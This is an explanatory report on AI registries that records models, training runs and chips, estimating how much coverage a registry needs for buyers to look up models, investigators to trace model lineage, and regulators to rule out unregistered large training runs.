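# Voluntary Registries of AI Models and Computing Power: Who Joins, and How Much Coverage They Need

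## What AI registries record and what they are for

An artificial intelligence (AI) registry is a maintained record of AI developers, their models, or the computations and hardware behind those models. Each entry has an identifier and a common set of fields. Many industries that can do serious harm already have similar registries. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a design for a national registry, lists these precedents. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps lists of drugs, medical devices and food plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a list of products containing nuclear material, and EU law requires chemical firms to register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year. AI registries are newer and mostly narrower. New York City began listing its own agencies' algorithmic tools after a 2019 mayoral order, and China announced a filing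 system for certain recommendation algorithms in 2021.

### Developers, models, training runs, chips

The word "registry" covers four kinds of record, depending on what each entry represents. A registry of developers lists organisations, with a legal name, an address and someone to contact about problems. A registry of models lists AI systems, ideally with their documented provenance (who built each model, from which earlier model, on what data, and with what later changes). A registry of training runs lists the long computations in which models learn from data, and it can include planned runs. A registry of chips or clusters lists hardware, either as individual chips or as data-centre installations in which thousands of chips work on one job.

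These records cover different things. If a company trains a large model and keeps it for internal use, the training would appear in a registry of training runs. The model would never have to appear in the registry of models that McKernon and colleagues propose, because their rules require registration only before public release. They concede that a model can do harm earlier, through theft or loss of control during testing, but they think registration during development would require much more government administration and much more cooperation from developers.

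A registry of clusters, by contrast, shows computing capacity but not what the owner did with it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, suggests that regulators keep one anyway, listing the size and owner of each known cluster, because the owners of large clusters are the most likely to train large models. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip performs close to 10^15 operations a second at its theoretical peak. A cluster of 100,000 of them, the size that xAI's Memphis site reached in July 2024, could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days if it ran at 40% of that peak. Few models had been trained with that many operations by mid-2025.

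Convergence Analysis' *AI Model Registries* (2024), a review of early regulation, warns that engineers also use "model registry" to mean a company's private store of model versions, which its staff use to compare training runs. Outsiders can't see this store, though much of the information in a public registry would come from it. People also use "provenance" for both registry entries and labels on AI-generated images, which are different things. A watermark or metadata tag is part of the image file and lets a viewer see that software made the image, whereas a registry entry describes the software.

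Critics and supporters of registries both tend to blur the distinction between registration, licensing and safety testing. Registration collects information, whereas a licence determines who may do something and a mandatory test determines whether a product passes. In the design of McKernon and colleagues, a developer could register and release a model that did badly in every test. They deliberately keep the three separate because they consider tests and security standards for AI too immature for anyone to know what enforcing them would do.

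### The two founding proposals

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) gave the idea its present form in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, a July commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They complained that governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about the new generative models, and that even the companies could only guess at what their rivals were building. They wanted a national registry for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest system at the time. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, but would not hand over the models or data files.

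The scheme was compulsory from the start. It would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model above the threshold. Deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, with removal from the registry as the minimum. Because officials could end a model's lawful use by removing it, registration would work much like a licence that anyone can get by filling in the form honestly.

Hadfield and colleagues expected nearly all compliance with a mandatory registry to come from people who mean no harm, and they saw part of its value in exposing those who evade even a light duty. This argument doesn't apply to a voluntary registry, because a missing entry is evidence of a breach only where the law requires one. A firm may be missing from a voluntary registry just because its lawyers haven't had time to deal with it.

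The 2024 design elaborates the same idea and involves some of the same people, so the two proposals shouldn't count as independent support for it. Hadfield is one of the design's four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it. McKernon and colleagues also make registration compulsory, with fines set as a share of a developer's turnover, but they rely mainly on customers to enforce it. Businesses that use a large model would have to check that its developer had registered it, and would face fines themselves if they didn't. McKernon and colleagues think compulsion is necessary because a developer who stays out saves time and may avoid later regulation, which is plausible. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how many developers would join voluntarily.

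### What goes into an entry

McKernon and colleagues want a minimal form that developers can fill in mostly with information they already have. Its fields fall into eleven groups. In the table, parameters (also called weights) are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training, and tokens are the small pieces, such as words or parts of words, that developers split training text into.

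| Field | What the developer would report | Already at hand, and how secret |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact; the model's name, version, status and release date | At hand, mostly public |
| Openness | Licence; whether users get the weights, the training data or the code | At hand, public |
| Size | Total parameters, to within 10%, and the average number active in use | Total at hand, the active average may need measuring; commercially sensitive |
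| Training compute | Operations used in training, retraining and fine-tuning, to within 10% | Easy to work out from hardware and training time; commercially sensitive |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5%, and types of data from a list | At hand; the sources, which the form omits, are a trade secret |
| Architecture | General type, number and kinds of layers, departures from standard designs | At hand; the details are a trade secret |
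| Hardware | Total speed of the clusters; own premises or cloud, and whose cloud | At hand; sensitive, and the form omits locations |
| Security | How the developer protects weights, data and code | At hand in large firms; useful to an attacker |
| Tests | Methods and results of whatever tests the developer ran | At hand; some results would help people misuse the model |
| Purpose | A few sentences on what the model does, with links to documentation | At hand, public |
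| Monitoring | What the developer watches after release and what triggers a response | At hand in large firms; partly sensitive |

So the burden on developers comes more from revealing secrets than from the paperwork. Architecture is the hardest case, because developers compete on it and officials can't easily check a description of it, so developers have reason to be vague. Training data is nearly as hard, since naming the sources can bring lawsuits and help competitors. To address this, the 2024 design keeps nearly everything confidential within government and gives the public only a search page that shows whether a given model has an entry.

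The design is weakest on provenance. Its summary lists the amount, type and provenance of the training data among the things to record, but the detailed recommendation omits the sources and leaves them for a later version. The design also has no field for the earlier model a developer started from. This is a serious omission for anyone tracing a model's lineage, the chain of earlier models from which it descends, and it matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can take and alter.

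Multiple versions of a model also complicate registration. OpenAI's GPT-3 began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues propose letting developers register a family of models by its most capable member, with a full new entry only when a version exceeds the previous best by some margin, such as 20% in size, training compute or data. To discourage developers from putting all their models into one family, the strictest rule that applies to any member would apply to every member.

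### How to count training compute

Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

For most language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

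training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter takes about twice as many, or four.

For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Compute-intensive models*, an online table of large models. Multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in Meta's own paper. Erben and colleagues compare this estimate with a fuller calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more.

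Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take. The 40% is an important assumption, since Erben and colleagues put the usual range at 20% to 60%.

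Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on any one token, and the rule counts only these active parameters. *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), the technical report on the DeepSeek-V4 models, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for the larger model, of which 49 billion are active, and more than 32 trillion training tokens. With the active parameters, the rule gives at least 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Using total parameters by mistake would give 3.1 × 10^26, about 33 times too much. Rounding the token count also matters, because 2 trillion more tokens would bring the estimate almost exactly to 10^25 FLOP, the level at which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities.

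A registry also has to decide which computation to count toward a model. Erben and colleagues would count whatever directly changes the parameters of the finished model. They would exclude abandoned experiments and the compute another model uses to write training text, though they note that a recital of the EU's AI Act lists such text among the things that improve a model before release. Suppose a developer merges ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The developer could defensibly report 10^26 or 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the compute of the largest component, and they admit that a developer could hide compute this way. The total of a registry's entries has no clear meaning until the registry picks one rule and every developer follows it.

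Outsiders can estimate compute without a registry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does so for hundreds of models, and its guide to the method, *Estimation*, gives the margins of error. Entries marked "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way, "likely" ones by a factor of ten, and "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4, by a factor of about 31. The 10% tolerance in the 2024 design is far tighter. For compute, at least, a truthful registry entry would give a government a good deal of information that it can't get from a well-run outside catalogue.

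### Four measures of coverage

Coverage is the share of all developers, models, compute or use that a registry accounts for. These four measures can differ widely. If seven of ten developers register and the other three hold 60% of the compute, coverage is 70% by developers and 40% by compute. Suppose the seven also publish 45 of the 50 models on the market, but these are small, and customers send 80% of their requests to models from the other three. The same registry then covers 90% of models, which is the figure a press release would presumably cite, and 20% of use.

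The total number of models may be unknown. In one count, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. The first model in its data to reach 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Both figures leave out models that nobody announced, so even if a registry listed every known model, its share of all models would be uncertain.

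Counting entries also overstates a registry's coverage, because an entry can be incomplete, late or false. If two of the seven developers leave the compute field blank and a third hasn't updated its entry for a year, only four of the ten have given a current figure. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year. A registry's design can also make entries late. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give first notice when they commit the chips, typically three to four weeks before training starts. If training then takes two to four months, a registry that takes entries only at release records a model roughly three to five months later than it could have, and testing before release adds to the delay.

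False entries are harder to deal with, though comparing the fields can expose some of them. Active parameters, tokens and compute must roughly satisfy the rule of six, and the chips and training time must give a similar compute total. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report both estimates, and that regulators look into any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. A careful liar could still make all the numbers agree. Finding an undeclared training run would take other evidence, such as cloud providers' records of their large customers or a report from an employee.

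### Voluntary, conditional and compulsory registration

Registration is voluntary when a developer can decline it without losing anything that depends on registering. It is conditional when no general law requires it but a buyer, publisher, supplier or platform does, so a developer who declines loses a sale, a publication or access to something. It is compulsory when the law requires it and penalises developers who don't register.

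The middle category includes a hospital's or ministry's own decision to buy only registered models, because a developer that doesn't register can still sell to everybody else. The 2024 design is compulsory, even though customers rather than the state would ask for proof of registration, because the law would fine customers who didn't ask. Businesses would be doing part of the state's checking.

### What a registry is good for

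How much obligation a registry needs depends on its purpose. The least demanding use is as a contact list. If a model starts to cause damage outside office hours, an official needs a name and a telephone number, and each entry is useful even if no other developer has joined. This information is easy to provide, and most of it is already public.

Producing statistics requires more than that. Governments would like to know how fast training compute is growing and who is using it. They can estimate this from a partial record if the missing developers resemble the registered ones, but there's little reason to expect that in a voluntary scheme. Selective participation, in which those who join differ from those who don't, distorts the result even when every entry is true. In the example above, the average registered developer holds just under 6% of all compute and the average unregistered one holds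 20%. An analyst who assumed the seven registered developers were typical would estimate the average developer's share at a little over half its true value.

Buyers would use a registry to check whether a model is registered and who is responsible for it. McKernon and colleagues suggest giving each model a public identifier and a digital certificate, similar to the certificates web browsers use to verify sites. For buyers, coverage should be measured by use, because they will soon stop searching a registry that lacks the most popular models. Tracing starts with an incident or a suspicious file and works back to a model and its developer, often through several earlier models. It requires a parent-model field, which the 2024 design lacks, and it can fail if any model in the chain is unregistered.

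The most ambitious use of a registry is to establish the claim that no one is doing a large training run outside it. A registry can list many developers and models and still miss such a run, so it has to cover very nearly all computing power. One unlisted cluster the size of the Memphis cluster in 2024, running for a month, would be enough to make that claim false.

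## Coverage needed to look up a model or trace its origins

When a model has no entry in the registry, a buyer has to decide how suspicious to be, and an investigator tracing the model's origins may have nowhere else to look. The calculations below use round numbers to illustrate how much coverage each needs, and aren't estimates for any real registry.

### What a missing entry tells a buyer

Call a model unsound if the buyer would reject it on knowing everything about it, for example because its developer stole the weights or hid a serious fault. Call every other model sound. Let c be the share of sound models in the registry and r the share of unsound ones. A missing entry is evidence against a model only if unsound models are missing more often than sound ones, and the likelihood ratio measures how much more often:

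likelihood ratio = (1 − r) / (1 − c)

The fraction is the chance that an unsound model is missing from the registry, divided by the chance that a sound one is. A missing entry multiplies the odds that the model is unsound by this ratio, so the buyer learns nothing if the ratio is 1, while a ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher.

The registry's best case is r = 0, where no unsound model registers. Suppose also that 1% of all models are unsound.

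| Sound models registered (c) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an unregistered model is unsound | Unregistered sound models for each unsound one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4% | 69 |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 1 |

In the middle row, 100 of the 10,000 models are unsound and 9,900 are sound. At 90% coverage, 990 of the sound models and all 100 unsound ones have no entry. The buyer's model is therefore one of 1,090 unregistered models, of which 100, or 9%, are unsound.

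At 30% coverage, the look-up is nearly useless, because finding that a model is unregistered raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that it is unsound only from 1% to 1.4%. A legal duty to check the registry wouldn't make the result more informative. Most of the gain comes between 90% and 99% coverage, where only 891 more sound models register, yet the chance that an unregistered model is unsound rises from 9% to 50%.

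The same registry is also more useful to a buyer who already doubts the seller. If 10% of models are unsound, a missing entry raises the chance that a model is unsound to 14% at 30% coverage and to 53% at 90%.

The value of c should also be specific to the kind of model the buyer is considering. A registry might list 99% of the models that large companies sell but 20% of those from universities. If a university's model has no entry, the ratio is only 1.25, even if the registry's overall coverage is high.

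### When unsound models register too

It is optimistic to assume that unsound models are never registered. In McKernon and colleagues' design, for example, registration doesn't depend on passing any test. If buyers come to trust registered models and nobody checks the entries, a dishonest seller has a good reason to register an unsound model.

Suppose half of the unsound models register while coverage of sound ones stays at 90%. The ratio falls from 10 to 5, and an unregistered model is unsound with probability 4.8% instead of 9%. If 90% of the unsound models register, the ratio is 1 and the buyer learns nothing from the look-up. At 95%, the ratio is 0.5, so a missing entry is weak evidence that the model is sound. This could happen if small honest teams skip the paperwork and fraudulent sellers always register.

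Very high coverage of sound models partly offsets the problem of unsound models registering too. If 99% of sound models and 90% of unsound ones are registered, an unsound model is still 10 times as likely as a sound one to be missing from the registry. The ratio is the same when 90% of sound models and no unsound ones are registered.

An entry is also less reassuring if some unsound models register. If none do, an entry shows that a model is sound. If half of the unsound models register and c is 90%, an entry lowers the chance that a model is unsound only from 1% to about 0.6%.

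The likely value of r depends on what is wrong with the model. Someone who has copied another company's weights must either stay out of the registry or lie in the entry and risk being caught later, while someone whose model just works badly risks little by registering it. For a buyer, a missing entry should therefore be stronger evidence of concealment than of poor quality. Measuring r would require an audit of a random sample of registered and unregistered models, because the registry alone doesn't contain enough information to calculate it.

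### Why long chains break

A model's origins get harder to trace each time someone modifies it. For example, a company might release a base model, which a university then fine-tunes, or trains further on specialised data. A start-up fine-tunes the university's version for customer service. A volunteer quantizes the start-up's version, rounding its numbers so that it fits in less memory, and a shop adapts the smaller model for its website. An investigator would have to follow four links to trace the shop's model back to the company's.

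If developers record each link with probability c, independently of the others, a four-link chain is complete with probability c^4. That is 41% when c is 80%, 66% when c is 90% and 81% when c is 95%. For 95% of four-link chains to be complete, developers would have to record 98.7% of links.

Real links aren't independent, largely because so many chains run through the same popular base models. If the developer of such a model doesn't say what it came from, every chain that passes through it breaks, and a single entry from that developer would add the missing link to thousands of chains. Failures are therefore clustered, and an average over all chains can hide the fact that thousands of broken chains share one missing entry.

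The average can also be higher or lower than c^4. Suppose developers record every link in half of all chains, perhaps those within well-run model families, and 60% of links in the other half. They still record 80% of links overall, but 56% of four-link chains are complete, compared with the 41% the formula gives. Suppose instead that developers always record the first three links, close to the famous base model, but record the last one only 20% of the time. The overall share is again 80%, but only 20% of chains are complete. The second pattern is worse for an investigator, who usually starts from the obscure model at the end of the chain.

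Most use involves chains of fewer than four links. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models derived two or more times accounted for 7% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a model is one step from its base, a registry that records 80% of links can be used to trace it 80% of the time. An incomplete chain can still be useful, since an investigator who can identify the base model but not the steps in between can warn the base model's developer.

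### Hugging Face as a test of voluntary records

Hugging Face is the largest available test of what developers document voluntarily. Each model on the site has an identifier and a page, with optional fields for its licence, base model and training data. The developer can also add a model card, which is a prose description of the model. The site mostly lacks the closed models that companies sell as online services, so it can show how fully developers fill in a record but not which companies would join a registry.

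Several studies have measured these records. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted model cards in 74,970 repositories as of October 2022. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected the metadata and cards of 1.86 million models. Longpre and colleagues used download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, and paid annotators to examine 2,875 of the most popular models, which accounted for about half of all downloads. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the base-model field of all 2,751,212 repositories in March 2026, for the design of a storage system that saves space by keeping only the differences between related models. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) counted licences.

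| What the developer provided | Share of models | Share of downloads, or of popular models |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 44% in 2022 (Liang and colleagues); 67% in 2025 (Laufer and colleagues) | 90.5% of downloads in 2022 (Liang and colleagues) |
| A licence | 35% (*The AI Community Building the Future?*) | 83% of downloads up to 2022, 69% in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) |
| The base model, in its metadata field | 25.8% in 2026 (Lan and colleagues) | 46% of the most-downloaded fifth of models (Lan and colleagues) |
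| Training data that outsiders can obtain | no comparable count | 79% of downloads up to 2022, 40% in 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) |

Popular models have better records, so coverage is much higher when measured by downloads than by number of models. The gap is largest in Liang and colleagues' count, where fewer than half of the models have model cards, but those models account for nine-tenths of downloads. (Their text gives the share of models as 44.2%, but the counts beside it give 42.8%.) Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, however. Longpre and colleagues warn that automated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses, and these date from a time when developers documented more.

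Lineage metadata is much poorer than model documentation in general. More than half of the most popular fifth of models don't name a base model in their metadata, and among models below the 40th percentile of downloads, more than 88% don't. A blank is correct for a model trained from scratch, but Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. If that is even roughly right, almost none of the blanks are correct. Lan and colleagues add that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage, so some of the filled fields are wrong too.

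With these figures in the earlier formulas, the base-model field is of little use for looking up a model or tracing its origins. If a filled field counts as an entry and no unsound model has one, a blank at 25.8% coverage has a likelihood ratio of about 1.35 as evidence that a model is unsound, and only 1.8 for the most popular fifth of models. A four-link chain would be complete about 0.4% of the time if every link had the average chance of being recorded, or about 4% at the popular models' rate.

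Missing links also make chains of models look shorter and rarer than they are. Among the relationships that developers had logged, Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, but only 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 of three. If developers log one link in four, an outsider sees only one in 64 three-link chains. Even so, some of the logged family trees run to nearly 40 generations.

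### What the cards leave out

The number of model cards is a poor measure of how many models can be traced to their parents, because even a long card can omit the parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. The study used a language model to read the remaining cards, and about a third of them contained nothing useful about where the model came from. A manual check of 500 cards found that many of the informative ones named only the original base model, not the immediate parent. The study estimated that fewer than 165,000 models, about a fifth of the total, had a card that identified the immediate parent.

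*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of models on the site have no card, which conflicts with the 33% in Laufer and colleagues' data. The higher figure most likely includes empty or uninformative cards, since the 2024 study's figure also rises to about 60% when those are added. The *Atlas* figure for licences is 8%, far below the 35% in the table, probably also because of different ways of counting.

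Models further down the chain also tend to have less documentation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". This is the unfavourable pattern from the worked example, in which records are good near the base model and poor at the far end, where an investigator is likely to start.

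The effort of writing a model card isn't much of an obstacle. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with 92 similar models that got no new card.

The trend in training data disclosure is worse than the trend in model cards. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models whose developers disclosed nothing about their data accounted for 9.8% of downloads up to 2022 and 43.1% in 2025. These figures understate how much is undisclosed across a whole chain of models, because the annotators judged a derived model only on the data its own developer had added. A fine-tuned model could count as fully disclosed even if nobody outside the original company knew the base model's training data.

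A registry could also announce 100% completion of its required fields and still contain little information about each model. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to turn the pages of 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads, into AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable lists of a model's components and sources. Every file had all the required fields, but these do little more than identify the model. The fields for limitations, environmental impact and responsible use were often weak or empty.

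Licensing is one area where this harms people further down a chain. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that in 15% of them the child had a different licence, usually a more permissive one. Some of those changes probably break the parent's terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. It found that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Of the applications built on models that did have the proper notices, only 5.75% kept them. An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms altogether.

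### Filling in blanks from what is already there

Some of the missing information exists elsewhere on the same page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested this on 2,055 derived models whose base model was known. With the base-model field removed, a simple program listed the model names in each card's text in order of appearance. The list included the right base model in 54.3% of cases, and when it did, that model nearly always came first. A statistical method that used only the network of known relationships ranked the right base model first 44% of the time.

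Combining card text with the network method worked better than using either alone. The study scores each case as 1 if the right base model ranks first, a half if it ranks second, a third if it ranks third, and so on. The average score was 0.54 for card text, 0.55 for the network method and 0.83 for the combination. These scores probably overstate performance across the whole site, because every model in the test already had an identified base model, and such models are likely to have better cards than the rest.

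In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's missing metadata from the settings in its configuration file and the tags on its page. Most language models come with a configuration file because software needs it to load them. In the paper's set of 317,133 language models, more than half of the fields for licence and for reuse method (such as fine-tuning, merging or quantizing) were empty. Predicting the missing values more than quadrupled the number of chains with a traceable reuse method, from 31,795 to 131,788. They describe this in the abstract as an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the newly traceable share of the final total.

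This method recovers how a developer changed a model, but only if the starting model is already known. Its licence predictions give nobody any rights, because a licence is a permission that the owner gives. Ajibode and colleagues suggest showing predictions to developers while they upload a model. This seems the best use of them, because a developer who only has to confirm a suggestion is less likely to leave the field blank.

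For the largest models, researchers can also reconstruct ancestry by hand. *Model Maps* (2026) did this for 15 model families from 13 organisations, using technical reports published between 2023 and 2025. This is feasible for a registry of a few dozen frontier models, but not for the millions of derived models.

### Tying an entry to a file

Anyone can put a well-known name on a model file, so a registry entry alone doesn't show a buyer that the file they received is the model it describes. Cryptographic signing connects the file to the entry. The common method for signing models is a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that builds on Sigstore, a software-signing system.

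The developer's software computes a hash of each file in the model's directory. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one weight gives a completely different string. The software then signs the hashes. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore can link the signature to an existing online account through a standard login, and how it writes the identity and the signature to a public log. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore uses short-lived keys, so the developer doesn't have to guard a secret key for years. If the registry entry includes the hashes and the signer's identity, a buyer can recompute the hashes and compare them with the entry to confirm that the files are the registered ones.

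A signature proves that a particular person or organisation vouched for particular files, but not how the model came to exist. A developer can sign a stolen model, or attach a valid signature to an entry that gives a false compute figure and lists no parent model. All the unsound models in the buyer's calculation could therefore have valid signatures.

To support claims about training, the record has to be made during training. Ordinary software already has a standard for this called SLSA, in which the build system records who ran the build, with what instructions and from which components. Erfan and colleagues describe similar tools for AI. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials during training, including hashes of the datasets, and AICert uses security hardware to tie a model to its training configuration and data. Such a record could show that a developer started from the declared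 parent, but not where the data came from before it reached the training machine.

Conversion is a more immediate problem, because quantizing a model changes every file and the original signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the "verifiability gap". It affects a lot of use, since Longpre and colleagues attribute 12% of downloads in 2025 to quantized models. Whoever converts a model would have to sign the new version and name the old one, which brings back the problem of the missing parent field. Signatures also don't help people who use a model through an online service, because they never receive the file.

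Publishers have been the first to adopt model signing. Nvidia said in July 2025 that it signs all of its own models in NGC, its software catalogue. There has been less progress in checking signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), users who download a model to run it still have to set up the check themselves. Among ordinary developers, signing was rare to begin with. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked at an older and simpler practice, signing each change to a repository, and found it in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%.

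### Finding a parent without the developer's help

If a developer won't name a model's parent, an investigator can compare the models themselves, because a derived model usually keeps many of its parent's output patterns. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that needs only the answers both models give to questions. It measures how similar the answers are, then compares this with the similarity between models known to be unrelated. If the pair is much more alike, the test classifies the models as related.

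Across more than 600 models, 5–10% of the relationships the test reported were false (90–95% precision), and it missed 10–20% of the real ones (80–90% recall). The models were small, from 30 million to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

The precision figure also depends on how many unrelated pairs the investigator tests. Suppose a test finds 85% of true parents and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. An investigator who tests 1,000 candidates, one of them the true parent, should expect about ten false matches, and only about one match in thirteen would be correct.

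Checking a parent that the developer has already declared is much easier. Suppose 90% of these declarations are true. If the same test finds a match, the declaration is almost certainly correct. If it finds none, the chance that the declaration is false rises from 10% to 42%, which is enough to justify asking the developer for evidence. The tests are therefore most useful for auditing parent fields that registries already have.

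Picking the single most similar candidate avoids a long list of matches but can identify the wrong model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on this approach or on thresholds chosen by trial and error. A merged model has several parents, so a single match can't identify them all. The nearest relative may also not be a parent. Lan and colleagues compared the weights of related models piece by piece and often found the closest match for a piece outside the declared base model.

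Comparing models' weights gives an investigator more information than comparing their answers, but it only works for models whose weights are available. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* uses weights to infer which models are related and which of two relatives came first. The computation required is an obstacle at scale, since the 2.75 million repositories on Hugging Face make about 3.8 trillion possible pairs. Lan and colleagues reduce the work by comparing compact fingerprints of the weights, but they designed the fingerprints to save storage, not to establish parentage.

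Even imperfect tests could complete many chains. If developers record 25.8% of links and a test recovers 85% of the rest, investigators would know roughly 89% of links and could complete 62% of four-link chains, compared with 0.4% from the records alone. This example assumes that the true parent is always among the candidates and ignores false matches, so the 89% and 62% figures are upper limits.

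It also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the test. *Stemma* (2026), a more recent method, states this assumption explicitly. It needs detailed access to the suspected parent, including the probabilities the parent assigns to each possible next word, but only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. It allows for normal fine-tuning and changes of settings, but not for a developer who has altered the model, or the service around it, to recognise the test questions and answer them differently. Investigators most need such a test for stolen or deliberately disguised models, and error rates from ordinary fine-tuned models are weak evidence of how it would perform on those.

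## Coverage needed to rule out unregistered large training runs

A buyer or investigator who has a model can look for its entry in the registry. Showing that nobody did a large training run outside the registry is harder, because a developer can keep the finished model secret, so the evidence has to come from the chips. If the registry lists nearly all the world's AI chips, the rest may be too few for a large training run. The relevant measure of coverage is therefore the share of the world's AI computing power that is registered.

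### How many chips can be missing

Let H be the size of the run in FLOP, a the number of useful operations one chip performs per second, and T the length of the run in days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each chip contributes 86,400·a·T operations, and the run takes H / (86,400·a·T) chips. Suppose N chips exist and the registry covers a share c of them. The (1 − c)·N chips outside it are too few for the run if

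(1 − c)·N < H / (86,400·a·T)

Dividing by N and rearranging gives the required coverage:

c > 1 − H / (86,400·a·T·N)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days, so a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. If the world had 10 million H100-equivalents (chips of all kinds, counted as the number of H100s with the same total performance), 32,000 would be 0.3% of them, and a registry would have to cover more than 99.7% to rule out an unregistered run of that size. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time takes ten times as many chips, which lowers the required coverage to 96.8%.

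There are now far more than 10 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million by the end of 2025, and its figures imply about 12 million by mid-2025. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on this estimate, gives the period as the year to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026.

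| Size of the run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Required coverage, 10 million chips | 20 million (end of 2025) | 31 million (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 99.97% | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 99.7% | 99.84% | 99.90% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 161,000 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| 10^27 | 322,000 | 96.8% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 68% | 84% | 90% |

The third row is for a training run the size of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known. Developers have disclosed little about their recent models, so there may well have been larger runs.

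The number of chips that can safely go unregistered doesn't depend on how many exist, so the required percentage rises as the stock grows. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows 2.6-fold again by mid-2027, ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP will take more than 99.96% coverage. The required percentage falls instead if the goal is only to rule out runs as large as the biggest known one. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the chip stock, so the largest runs take up a growing share of all chips.

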